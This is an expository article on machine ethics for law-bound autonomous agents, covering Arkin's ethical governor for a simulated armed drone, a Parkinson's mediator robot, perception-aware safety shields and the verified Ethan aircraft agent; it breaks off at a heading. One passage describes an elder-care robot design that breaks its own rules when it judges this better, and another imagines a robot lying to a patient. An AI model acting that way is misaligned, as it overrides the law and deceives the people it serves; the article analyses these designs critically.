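# Machine Ethics for Autonomous Agents Bound by Law

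## What the law asks of an agent that decides for itself

Researchers in machine ethics write programs that weigh right and wrong when a robot or a piece of software chooses an action. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) dates the field's rapid growth from a 2006 workshop. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) describes the field's aim as getting autonomous systems to uphold the "ethical, legal and societal norms" around them. Legal norms have received less attention than ethical ones. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that follow the laws of war, the rules of the air or the Highway Code, but most of the systems it surveys start from a moral theory or from people's moral judgements. It is an open question how well these ethics-based systems would serve an agent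 that also has to obey the law.

For decades this question rarely arose, because designers could settle the ethical and legal issues before delivery. Industrial robots could hurt people, but they worked in closed-off areas that only trained staff entered. Machines that shared space with the public, such as pool cleaners, were too weak to do harm. Dennis and Slavkovik point out that automated cars and assisted-living devices work around untrained people and can hurt them, and that buyers now adapt off-the-shelf systems to tasks no designer foresaw.

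### Four kinds of ethical machine, three ways to build one

The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four classes in 2006, and most of the literature still uses them. Ethical-impact agents affect people's lives but have no ethics built in. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys that replaced enslaved children in Qatar. Implicitly ethical agents behave well because their designers prevented them from doing otherwise. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum, though nothing in its program represents honesty. Explicitly ethical agents represent ethical considerations and compute with them, much as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. Full ethical agents, of which humans are the only accepted examples, make moral judgements and justify them, and have consciousness, free will and intentionality.

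Dennis and Slavkovik argue that implicit ethics is the better choice wherever it is sufficient, because engineers can examine the machine's moral choices while they build it. They reserve explicit ethics for settings too complex or unpredictable to examine in advance. The same goes for law. A medicine cabinet that stays locked until a nurse scans a valid prescription is implicitly lawful. Much legal compliance should probably work this way, but problems arise when the machine has discretion.

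Some philosophers doubt that the field has a stable subject. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that weak versions of machine ethics credit a machine with "having an ethics" on terms nobody would normally accept, while strong versions describe moral agents that may not exist. This is a good objection to talk of moral machines but a weaker one to the engineering, since a program can compare actions by their ethical features without being a moral agent, and a court can ask whether an action met the legal conditions without asking whether the machine reflected on them.

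Builders of explicitly ethical systems work in one of three ways:

- **Top-down:** the engineer takes a theory or a set of rules and encodes it. Zhong and colleagues describe a hand-drawn decision tree for driving, in which an object less than forty metres ahead can lead to emergency braking.
- **Bottom-up:** the system learns from examples. Delphi, a language model from 2021, learned from a large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations; its critics showed that rewording a question could change the answer.
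- **Hybrid:** the two are combined. In MedEthEx, a 2006 adviser for health workers, an ethicist supplied the right answer for a set of training cases, and the program worked out from them how the duties of medical ethics rank against one another.

Law seems well suited to a top-down approach because its rules are already written down. Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that top-down systems are also easier to check, because computer scientists have long proved things about programs that reason with symbols. But statutes are full of words like "reasonable" and "informed", and encoding them takes judgement that the text does not supply.

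### A robot that hands out medicine

A single example will carry the rest of the argument. Imagine a care robot in the flat of an elderly patient. It has real ancestors: Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe a small humanoid robot, run in simulation, that chose among six actions, such as recharging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and alerting an overseer. The imagined robot goes one step further and hands over the tablets. Suppose that the law where it works allows this only under a valid prescription, between seven and nine in the morning, with the patient's consent, and provided that the robot makes a record. (Real rules differ from country to country.)

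Each of those requirements is a norm, a rule that makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, uses the word for a constraint on one agent's behaviour that keeps order among many agents. A norm may come from law, ethics or a care company's policy. "Record every dose" is a norm whichever of these it comes from, but the source matters a great deal when two norms conflict.

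Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. O(p) means "it is obligatory that p", so p is forbidden when O(not p) holds and permitted when it does not. An important difference from the ordinary logic of facts is that p does not follow from O(p). If the robot must record every dose and fails to record Tuesday's, the obligation still held on Tuesday, and a program can then reason about what the robot should do after the failure.

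A BDI agent is a program that chooses plans using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which are technical labels for entries in a data store. The robot's beliefs might include "it is 8.10" and "the morning compartment is full". Its desire is that the patient has her morning tablet, and its intention is the plan it has chosen, to carry the cup to the bedroom and ask. If the robot then adds the belief that the prescription ran out yesterday, a rule can cancel the plan. Because all of this is written in readable rules, an inspector can trace why the robot acted as it did.

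Model checking is an automatic search through every possible run of a model to see whether a stated property always holds. For example, a robot that hands out medication might rely on three yes-or-no facts: whether the prescription is valid, whether the time is right, and whether the log already shows today's dose. These combine in eight ways. A model checker tests all eight against the property "if the log shows today's dose, the robot does not hand over another" and either confirms the property or produces a case that breaks it. Real agents have far more cases, but the principle is the same. Dennis and Slavkovik state that the check shows only that the system chooses correctly given the information it has. If the log is missing today's dose, the robot can give the patient a second tablet even though the property has been proved.

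### Three tests

**Uncertainty.** Suppose the compartment is empty and the log is blank. The patient may have taken the tablet herself, or it may have rolled under the bed. Giving her another risks a double dose, and withholding it risks a missed one. The sensible choice depends on how likely each explanation is and how much harm each mistake would do with this drug. A rule that takes only "taken" or "not taken" as input cannot account for either. Most work in machine ethics has avoided this problem. Dennis and Slavkovik observe that authors throughout the literature assume, usually without saying so, that the ethical reasoner is given complex and nuanced information. Dennis and Fisher found in 2018 that the published case studies either used very simple ways of assessing evidence or had an "oracle" supply the facts.

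The empty compartment is a case of factual uncertainty, in which the robot does not know the facts or what its action will cause. Normative uncertainty is ignorance of which norm applies, what it means, or which moral theory is right. For example, if the prescription reads "one each morning, with food" and by half past eight the patient has had only a cup of milky tea, it is unclear whether a tablet now would be the dose the doctor ordered or one that nobody authorised. A better sensor would show where the missing tablet went, but it takes a pharmacist, a regulator or a court to settle what "with food" means. A designer could assign probabilities to both questions and use them in the same formula, but it is far from clear that this is legitimate. A 60 per cent chance that the tablet is under the bed is ordinary evidence about the world, whereas the same chance that an act is lawful may be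 a reason to stop and ask.

A robot that relies on a patient's consent needs nested beliefs, meaning beliefs about what the patient believes. Suppose the robot offers her a blood-pressure tablet and she nods. Her nod counts as consent only if she understands what she is agreeing to, and it counts for little if she thinks the tablet is a vitamin. She may also nod because she expects the robot to report a refusal to her daughter. To recognize that this consent is doubtful, the robot would have to represent her belief about its own future conduct. Dennis and Fisher raise a milder case in their 2018 paper, in which a home-support robot's owner smokes. Whether the robot may interfere depends on whether he knows the risks, so it should find out and, if he does, leave him alone.

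A **regulated action** is lawful only under conditions such as authority, licence, consent, a deadline or a record. These conditions can apply at different times. When the robot hands over the tablet, the prescription must already exist, the handover must meet the time limit, and a record must follow. A component that checks only the current action will therefore miss some conditions. For example, if the robot's log is out of service, it may have no lawful way to hand over the tablet, even if every other condition is met. The robot can also lose its authority because of an event elsewhere. If the doctor withdraws the prescription at 8.05, the robot may no longer hand over the tablet, even though nothing else in the bedroom has changed.

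### Where ethics and law part company

A robot could pass all three tests with respect to the law and still behave badly. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) called the law a second-best standard for ethical machines because it doesn't cover most questions of daily morality. Their example is lying, which is legal in most contexts. A care robot might break no statute by falsely telling a patient every evening that her son had called, to keep her calm, but most people would be appalled to learn of it.

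An action can also be right but unlawful. Suppose the tablet prevents seizures, the prescription lapsed at midnight, and nobody can reach the doctor before Monday. Handing it over is arguably right, but it is unlawful unless the law has an emergency exception that covers machines. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2024 design for an elder-care robot that can temporarily break its own rules when stored expert knowledge favours doing so. This is sensible if the rule is the care company's policy, but if it is a statute, the designers have built a machine that deliberately breaks the law, even if for a kind reason. They would need to know which kind of rule they were letting it break.

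Dennis and Fisher reason in their 2024 paper that explicitly ethical systems are not full moral agents, so the developer or deployer must make sure that the machine's reasoning is ethical. Tolmeijer and colleagues report a distinction that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders draw between accountability and responsibility. An agent is morally *accountable* for an event if it is the source of that event and the event is open to moral assessment. To be morally *responsible*, it must also have had the right intentional states. On that account, the robot could be accountable for a double dose, but the responsibility would lie elsewhere, perhaps with the programmer who let a blank log mean "not taken", or with the care company that never connected the log to the nurses' records.

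This is a moral argument, and legislators may divide liability differently. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether Moor's four classes are still useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act and its planned liability rules. However liability is divided, the practical result for a builder is much the same. Before the robot goes into the flat, somebody who can be sued or blamed needs grounds for thinking it will behave acceptably.

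### What the surveys counted

Those grounds are weak. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up the authors they found, and collected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. More than half of the papers offered no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked scenarios. About half of the rest used tests, and the others used formal proofs. Roughly three in four of the machines needed a person to prepare the input by hand, so a person had already done the hard part of the uncertainty test before the program started.

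Later surveys found more systems, but researchers evaluated them in much the same way. Nearly half of the top-down papers that Zhong and colleagues examined had no evaluation. They suggest this was often because nobody had built enough of the system to test. Bottom-up systems were usually evaluated, mostly by comparing their answers with people's opinions. Vishwanath and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards and penalties. They narrowed 605 search results to 62 papers according to their introduction, or 48 according to their method section. The research teams shared so few test settings that they generally compared their systems with programs that had no ethics. The settings included a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts was wrong. Patient consent appeared as an example only once.

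Tests of language models have a similar gap. According to *ABHBench* (2026), most of them measure whether a model's choices in written scenarios match human moral standards, and largely leave out how an autonomous system should itself reason and act. *Position* (2026), a paper on the same tests, cites a review that found even studies of a model's justifications do not check whether the reasoning supports the decision.

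The standards used to evaluate these systems also fit law poorly. Nallur found that many builders count a system as a success if it resolves an ethical dilemma in a particular way. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes another proposal, the "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if a significant number of its answers match an ethicist's. Matching most of the time may be to an adviser's credit, but it does not excuse an agent that gives a single unlawful dose. Few of the systems in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues had "laws" as their standard, and one of those was a humanoid robot whose makers checked it against Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Ronald Arkin's 2007 design for military robots did take its rules from the laws of war, but the survey lists example scenarios as its only evaluation.

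## The ethical governor for military robots

In 2009, Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology turned Arkin's 2007 design into a working prototype, an "ethical governor" for a simulated armed drone. Dennis and Fisher note that people in the field generally credit the Georgia Tech group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The governor is unusually relevant to questions about law because its rules came from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, the orders specifying when a force may fire on a given mission.

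The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe bounds. Arkin's version sits between the program that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It evaluates only proposals that involve lethal force, and it can allow the attack, change how the drone would carry it out, or stop it.

### From sensor data to permission to fire

The governor's evidence generator first turns sensor readings, the proposed action, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "target is within the kill zone" (the area where orders allow attacks) or "target is near a cultural landmark". It posts these to a shared store called the evidence blackboard, which the rule-checking part of the governor reads. The generator recomputes everything each time the controller proposes an attack, so no outdated assertions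 remain.

The rules sit in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which seldom change, and short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each rule is a record that states whether it is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active, what it means in ordinary English, and what logical formula triggers it. The formula for protecting cultural property is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", where "discriminated" means that the drone has identified the target as an enemy. Arkin's team had deontic logic in mind for the full design, but the prototype used ordinary true-or-false logic. "Forbidden" and "obligatory" were labels on the records, and they got their meaning from the order of the checks:

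1. **Prohibitions.** The governor evaluates every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
2. **Obligations.** If no prohibition applies, at least one active obligation must, such as a rule of engagement that enemy convoys must be attacked. Otherwise the governor blocks the attack and the drone carries on with its mission.
3. **Proportionality.** The governor searches the available weapons and release positions, discards any combination that would break a prohibition, and looks for the one that does least harm to bystanders and buildings while still stopping the target.

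The second check lets the drone fire only where its orders require it, which is stricter than the rule for a soldier, who may fire where the law permits it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) defend this restriction in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, arguing that explicit obligations make it easier to establish who is responsible for an attack.

The designers based the third check on the work of the philosopher Michael Walzer. The doctrine of double effect allows an action with a bad effect if the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means, and if the good outweighs it. Walzer's stricter version, double intention, adds that the attacker must try to reduce the harm. The governor has no intentions that anyone could examine, so the designers used a search for the least harmful option as a substitute.

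The governor then uses a table to decide how much harm is acceptable, based on the target's military necessity, graded from 1 to 5. A grade-1 target justifies no collateral damage, grade 2 a low level, grades 3 and 4 a medium level, and grade 5 a high level. Arkin's team called these values hypothetical. A real table would be hard to write because international humanitarian law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage, but gives no figures. Always permitting high damage at grade 5 also looks wrong, since harm can be excessive however important the target is.

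### The cemetery and the convoy

The team demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. They set the drone's controller to attack any enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In one scenario, enemy fighters have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The blackboard holds assertions that the target is a group of fighters, that the drone has identified them, that they are in the zone and that a cultural landmark is nearby. The identification and the nearby landmark together trigger the prohibition on attacking cultural property. The governor blocks the attack and reports the responsible rule to the planning system. Arkin and colleagues based the scenario on a September 2006 Associated Press report that the military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

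The other scenario puts an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a stationary taxi. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation to attack convoys applies, so the governor moves on to proportionality. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid, or the flats, which the convoy is not important enough to justify. It approves the attack after finding a position that spares both buildings. The people in the taxi may still die, but the convoy is a grade-2 target, for which the table allows "low" collateral damage, and their possible deaths fall within that limit.

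These runs demonstrate the design but do not measure how often the governor reaches the right answer across many varied situations. Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied the necessary information up front. Arkin and colleagues describe the work as "proof of concept only" and do not claim that their constraints capture everything a battlefield would require.

### What a certainty threshold throws away

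In the governor's design, the perception system assigns each possible target a certainty between 0 and 1. Whoever prepares the mission sets a threshold, and a target that clears it counts as identified. The logic receives only this result, without the certainty value.

In an invented example with a threshold of 0.90, one target scores 0.91 and another 0.999. Both produce the same assertion, "TargetDiscriminated". If the scores are accurate, about 90 in every 1,000 targets like the first would not be the enemy, compared with one in 1,000 like the second. If a mistake would kill four farmers, the expected number of farmers killed is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 in the first case and 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 in the second. The proportionality check cannot account for this ninetyfold difference, because it counts the harm to bystanders and treats the identity of the target as settled.

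The chance of error also grows when a decision depends on several assertions. If the drone assigns a probability of 0.91 to the target being an enemy and 0.91 to it being inside the kill zone, and the two errors are independent, the probability that both assertions are true is about 0.83. Together they would fail the certainty test that each passed separately.

Prohibitions raise what is probably a worse problem. A high threshold for "enemy" makes the drone more cautious, but a high threshold for "hospital" makes it less so. If the drone is 60 per cent sure that a building is a hospital, no assertion about a hospital reaches the blackboard, and the rule that protects hospitals never applies. (This assumes that the logic treats a missing assertion as false, which is the usual arrangement in a simple system.)

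Some part of the system must eventually turn probabilities into a decision, since the drone either fires or does not. The designers suggested that the drone could manoeuvre for a better look if identification was too uncertain. But the certainty needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and the governor discards the probability before it estimates that harm. Arkin's team openly called it a major assumption of their research that accurate identification, with measures of its uncertainty, is achievable despite the fog of war.

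The design has no way to represent normative uncertainty. Whoever writes the constraints must decide how close to a cemetery counts as "near" and whether a ruined school is still cultural property, and the governor then applies those decisions as if they were certain.

### Surrender and other people's beliefs

The governor does not represent what people believe about one another. This matters most when a fighter surrenders. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies that person as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. But something must first determine that the person has surrendered. A camera may record the same movement when a man raises his hands to surrender to a drone and when he raises them to wave to a friend across the road. Only in the first case is he trying to convince whoever controls the drone that he has stopped fighting.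 To tell the two cases apart, a system would need some estimate of what the man thinks the other side will conclude.

### Two keys, one signature and a red button

The governor does somewhat better on regulated action. Each constraint is labeled with its origin, so the system can distinguish a law of war from a rule that applies only to the current mission. An agent with permission to break some of its rules would need to make this distinction. Nobody can change the legal constraints in long-term memory without special "two-key" permission. When the governor blocks an attack, the operator is told why.

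A companion program, the responsibility advisor, requires people to authorize a mission and explicitly accept responsibility for it before the robot leaves. Arkin and colleagues wrote it partly in answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime the weapons committed. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training, which the program checks against a stand-in for a military network. The operator then picks a mission that a commander has already approved, reads its obligations one at a time alongside relevant cases from the news, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since training, and types a name to accept responsibility.

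In a feasibility test, an experimenter played a naive user, and the program displayed the right warnings. The test left the question of whether such warnings change what operators do to later experiments. The program also cannot detect whether the operator has understood an obligation or merely clicked past it. A typed signature establishes whom to blame, but Sparrow's complaint was that blaming the commander would be unjust. If the drone mistakes a wedding for a gathering of fighters in a way no operator could have foreseen, the signature doesn't obviously make the blame any fairer.

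Operators can also overrule the governor. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the negative override was like a big red button for "don't shoot", and that the positive override is for a human who insists on an attack the robot has refused. A single operator can use the negative override to stop an attack instantly. The positive override requires coded authorisation from two people, who must first go through each rule they are about to break, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave the positive override out of the design.

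Their formula for combining these signals has an odd feature. It is an "exclusive or", which means that an override flips whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Do not fire |
| Do not fire | On | Fire |
| Fire | Off | Fire |
| Fire | On | Do not fire |

Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator presses the red button to stop it. A second later, an ambulance pulls up and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, the formula yields "fire". The two-person procedure ought to prevent this, but the formula does not. Treating the stop as a separate signal that always prevents firing would be safer.

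The governor handles conditions that extend over time less well. If somebody withdraws a mission's authority halfway through and the constraint database reflects it, the governor will apply the change at the next proposed attack. But each formula concerns only the present moment, so a governor of this kind in the medication robot could not check, after a handover, that the robot had recorded the dose. The 2009 governor is an early and fairly simple case of what engineers now call runtime enforcement, which means checking and correcting a system's actions as it runs.

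A veto is also appropriate only if doing nothing is acceptable. It is usually acceptable for a drone to hold its fire, but a care robot that withholds a pill may harm the patient. This is one reason some later governors rank the available options instead of vetoing them.

### A governor for Parkinson's patients and their carers

Arkin's group later adapted the architecture for health care. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, designed a robot for sessions between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so that the caregiver misreads the patient's feelings and the relationship suffers. Unlike the earlier governor, which monitored the drone's own proposed actions, this one monitors the people in the room and intervenes only when someone breaks a rule.

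There are six rules. Four prohibit the patient from yelling, swearing, interrupting or withdrawing into silence, one obliges the patient to stay until the session ends, and one requires everybody's safety. The robot again converts measurements into yes-or-no evidence. To detect yelling, it measures the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes, and the rule fires if the voice stays a set amount above that average for a set time. The robot might then say "Let's calm down now" and turn its head towards the patient. If several rules fire at once, an expert's ranking decides which takes priority, with safety first. The program also drops responses that have already failed to help.

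Parkinson's disease often weakens the voice, so a rule that fires when the patient's voice stays below a certain volume could fire because of a symptom rather than reluctance to talk. The system is supposed to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver, but five of its six rules concern only the patient's conduct, and a caregiver could shout throughout the session without triggering the rule on yelling. The patient's "obligation" to stay comes from clinical literature on rapport, whereas the law normally allows a competent adult to walk out of a therapy session. The robot only asks the patient to come back, which is harmless enough, but a stronger intervention under the same rule might not be lawful.

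An occupational-therapy expert reviewed the rules and asked for responses that did not blame patients. According to the project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the team then put the system on a humanoid robot, filmed staged interventions, and interviewed people aged 60 or over about whether the robot had responded appropriately. The interviews provided useful opinions on the robot's responses but could not establish how often its sensors would misjudge a real session.

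A second component, the ethical adaptor, comes closer to modelling minds. It compares the patient's level of shame with the caregiver's level of empathy and responds with gestures when the gap is too large. *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2015) sets out the basis for computing the shame. People are often ashamed because of what they believe others think of them, but an estimate of a patient's level of shame does not include that belief. It would not show, for example, whether she agreed to something only because she thought her caregiver would be annoyed if she refused.

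### Recent work on the perception assumption

Both governors are now of historical interest, but some recent work still relies on the assumption behind them. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) includes an invented case of an autonomous weapon that may act only if it can distinguish targets from non-targets. The target classifier in this case has a precision of 85 per cent, so 15 of every 100 things it labels as targets are something else. The paper nevertheless describes the recognition system as "trusted" and treats its scores as reliable.

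Some researchers working on shields, components that block unsafe actions much as a governor does, have dropped the assumption of perfect perception. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reports that agents with fallible perception were less likely to reach unsafe states with its shield than with shields built on that assumption. It also warns that shields in general can leave an agent stuck in a state where they permit no action.

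In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) model the uncertainty in more detail. They use labelled examples to estimate how often a neural network gives each report in each true state of the world. They express each estimate as a range, because a limited number of examples cannot establish an exact rate. While the agent runs, the shield keeps a range of probabilities for each state and updates it with every report. It allows an action only if the action's lowest probability of being safe, given these ranges, meets a threshold.

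Their worked example has two states and an action that is safe only in the first. The probability of the first state starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a report that it would give 70 to 90 per cent of the time in the first state and 20 to 40 per cent of the time in the second. The worst case combines the lowest starting probability with the weakest evidence:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54

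The best case comes to about 0.87. With a threshold of 0.6, the shield blocks the action, even though most of the range lies above that threshold. Like Arkin's governor, the shield ends with a yes or a no, but it applies the threshold after combining the evidence, whereas the governor applied it before any reasoning began. The shield's guarantee holds only over a fixed number of steps and only if the network's true error rates fall within the estimated ranges, and unfamiliar conditions could push them outside those ranges. The full method was also too slow for the largest models tested.

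An agent can perceive its surroundings accurately and still behave badly. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) found this in *REBAR* when they tested a simulated drone that had to recognise objects from camera images. REBAR, a benchmark funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, runs an autonomous system through many variations of a mission. Testers can replace the drone's own vision with perfect information to separate errors of sight from errors of reasoning. Across 215 configurations, the drone classified civilians, enemies and other objects well and usually accomplished its mission. But even in easy conditions, it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, and Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

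REBAR's main score leaves out failed checks, so a run with a failure can score higher than a flawless one. In one of the paper's examples, the run with a failure gets 50 points and the flawless run gets 30. The failure does lower a separate confidence figure, from 100 to about 67 per cent, and that figure matters more for an agent that must obey the law. The drone was also only a simple demonstration program. The paper's conditions for engaging a target cover how confident the identification is, whether it holds from several angles, and whether the label stays the same from frame to frame. They don't cover who else is nearby, which Arkin's governor would at least have checked.

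## Verified ethical agents in an aircraft and a smart home

A veto does little to help an aircraft whose brakes have just failed, because continuing straight ahead is also a choice. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presented Ethan, a programming language for agents in this position. An Ethan agent ranks its remaining plans and carries out the least bad one.

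Dennis and colleagues were motivated by certification, the process in which a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration decides whether an aircraft may fly. Regulators assume that a human pilot has ordinary decency and will break a rule of the air if necessary to save a life. Nobody can assume this of a program, but people can inspect one. The researchers therefore wanted a verified ethical agent, one whose decision procedure has been mathematically proven to meet a stated specification.

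### Plans, labels and ranks

Ethan extends Gwendolen, an existing language for BDI agents. The programmer writes the agent's ordinary plans in advance. Ethan assumes that these plans are ethical and that they follow the Rules of the Air, the regulations on such matters as which way to turn and how low to fly. Ethical reasoning starts only when the ordinary plans run out:

1. The agent works towards its goal with its ordinary plans and tries each applicable plan once.
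2. If no plan applies, or none has worked, the agent sends its goal and a list of relevant ethical concerns to a separate planner.
3. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it puts at risk.
4. The agent carries out the best-ranked plan. If that fails, it moves on to the best of the rest.

A concern must be concrete before anyone can label a plan with it. "Do not harm people" is too general, because moving ten metres to the left could injure somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but is usually harmless in the air. The programmer therefore lists the observable events that would count as a breach in each phase of flight and ranks them, with higher numbers for graver breaches. Every concern is a soft constraint, which the agent may break when every alternative is worse.

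To compare plans *p* and *q*, let *n*ₖ(*p*) be the number of rank-*k* concerns that *p* puts at risk. Ethan finds the highest rank *k* at which *n*ₖ(*p*) and *n*ₖ(*q*) differ, and the plan with the smaller number at that rank is more ethical. If the numbers are equal at every rank, the plans tie. Less serious concerns therefore affect the comparison only when the plans are tied on all the more serious ones.

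In the brake-failure scenario, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes:

| Route | Manned aircraft (rank 4) | People (rank 3) | Airport hardware (rank 2) | Own aircraft (rank 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
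| Turn left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent rejects going straight on at rank 4, although that route puts only one concern at risk and the others each put two at risk. It then rejects turning right at rank 3, so the aircraft turns left and probably flattens some runway lights.

In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. It can land in a field with people in it (rank 5), in a field crossed by power lines, or on an empty public road. The last two options endanger critical infrastructure (rank 4), but landing under the power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3), so Ethan chooses the road.

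These answers are sensible, but they depended heavily on the plans and labels the agent was given. The prototype had no real planner. Dennis and colleagues wrote a stand-in for each scenario that returned a fixed set of plans with the labels already attached.

### One chance in a thousand

The labels record that a plan risks a collision but not how likely the collision is. Suppose something blocks the left-hand route. The manned aircraft has almost cleared the runway, so going straight on has a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting it, while turning right has a 1-in-2 chance of hitting the member of staff. Ethan still turns right, because rank 4 outweighs rank 3 whatever the probabilities. If the manned aircraft carries four people and any collision kills everyone it hits, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 for going straight on and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for turning right, which is 125 times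 as many.

Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. A plan that endangers one person therefore ranks the same as a plan that endangers fifty.

A real planner would also need to ignore risks below some cut-off, since almost any movement of an aircraft carries a tiny risk of hitting somebody. If the cut-off were 1 in 500, the route straight ahead would have no label and would become the best plan. Arkin's certainty threshold has the same problem.

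### Breaking a rule of the air to avoid a collision

In the scenario that involves the most law, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require both aircraft to turn right. Ethan's ordinary plan does this, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The stand-in planner then offers three more options. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk, could also hit objects on the ground (rank 3), and breaks a rule against low flying (rank 2). Ethan turns left, but the intruder matches the turn, so Ethan returns to base, which avoids a collision.

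Legal rules and ethical concerns share one ranking here, in which both kinds of collision are worse than breaking either legal rule. That seems right for aircraft, since a pilot should make a forbidden left turn rather than hit another aircraft. The left turn may even be lawful, because the Rules of the Air also require an aircraft's commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. But Ethan cannot represent a lawful exception, so it records a breach of rank 2 whether or not the law excuses the turn.

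The ranking also doesn't separate the law from the owner's interests. In the fuel scenario, "Do not damage own aircraft" ranks below the low-flying rule, but nothing in Ethan stops a designer from reversing them, and the aircraft would then break the law to protect its undercarriage. The medication robot could fail in the same way if the care company ranked a missed dose as worse than an unauthorised one. It would then hand over tablets on a lapsed prescription and record this as its most ethical plan.

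The planner's label for the left turn also doesn't mention a possible collision. The turn-right rule works partly because each pilot expects the other to follow it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the intruder might be an ill-trained new pilot. If he freezes, then remembers the rule and turns right just as Ethan turns left, both aircraft will move to the same side. This risk depends on what the pilot believes Ethan will do, and Ethan has nowhere to store a nested belief, meaning a belief about another agent's belief.

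### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues checked the head-on scenario with AJPF, a model checker that works on the agent's program itself. They let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment, so the search covered every order in which the emergency plans might succeed or fail. They proved four properties, one for each concern. This is the property for hitting an aircraft, written φ₄:

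□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

The square means "always", and B means "the agent believes". Whenever the agent selects a plan that risks hitting an aircraft, every plan it has not yet tried must carry that risk too. The other three properties follow the same pattern but list more breaches that count as equally bad or worse. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

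The four properties do not quite prove that the agent picks the most ethical plan. After the left turn fails, both remaining plans risk hitting an aircraft, and the emergency landing risks two further breaches. An agent that chose the landing would still satisfy all four properties, because its only alternative also carries a rank-4 risk. Dennis and colleagues note that more properties of the same kind can prove that the agent picks the most ethical plan.

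In their later journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) say such a proof shows only that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof assumes that the labels, the ranking and the planner are correct.

An inconsistency in the 2013 paper shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on the ranking. The text gives hitting a manned aircraft rank 4 and damaging one's own aircraft rank 1, but the code listing for the brake failure reverses the numbering of the four concerns, presumably by mistake. An agent that used the listing's numbers with the text's rule would treat damage to itself as the gravest breach and drive straight at the manned aircraft. A proof that the agent follows its ranking would still hold for that agent.

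Ethan also assumes that only one ranking applies at a time, since an aircraft is in only one phase of flight. Dennis and colleagues explain that if contexts overlap, an agent may be unable to rank some harms against each other. Suppose one context ranks damage to property below harm to animals, and another ranks damage to property below a breach of privacy. Neither ranks harm to animals against a breach of privacy, so the agent cannot choose between a plan that risks one and a plan that risks the other. Such overlap is common in law. A drone inspecting a port may come under aviation rules, harbour bylaws and data-protection law at once.

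### The Rules of the Air in twenty-three properties

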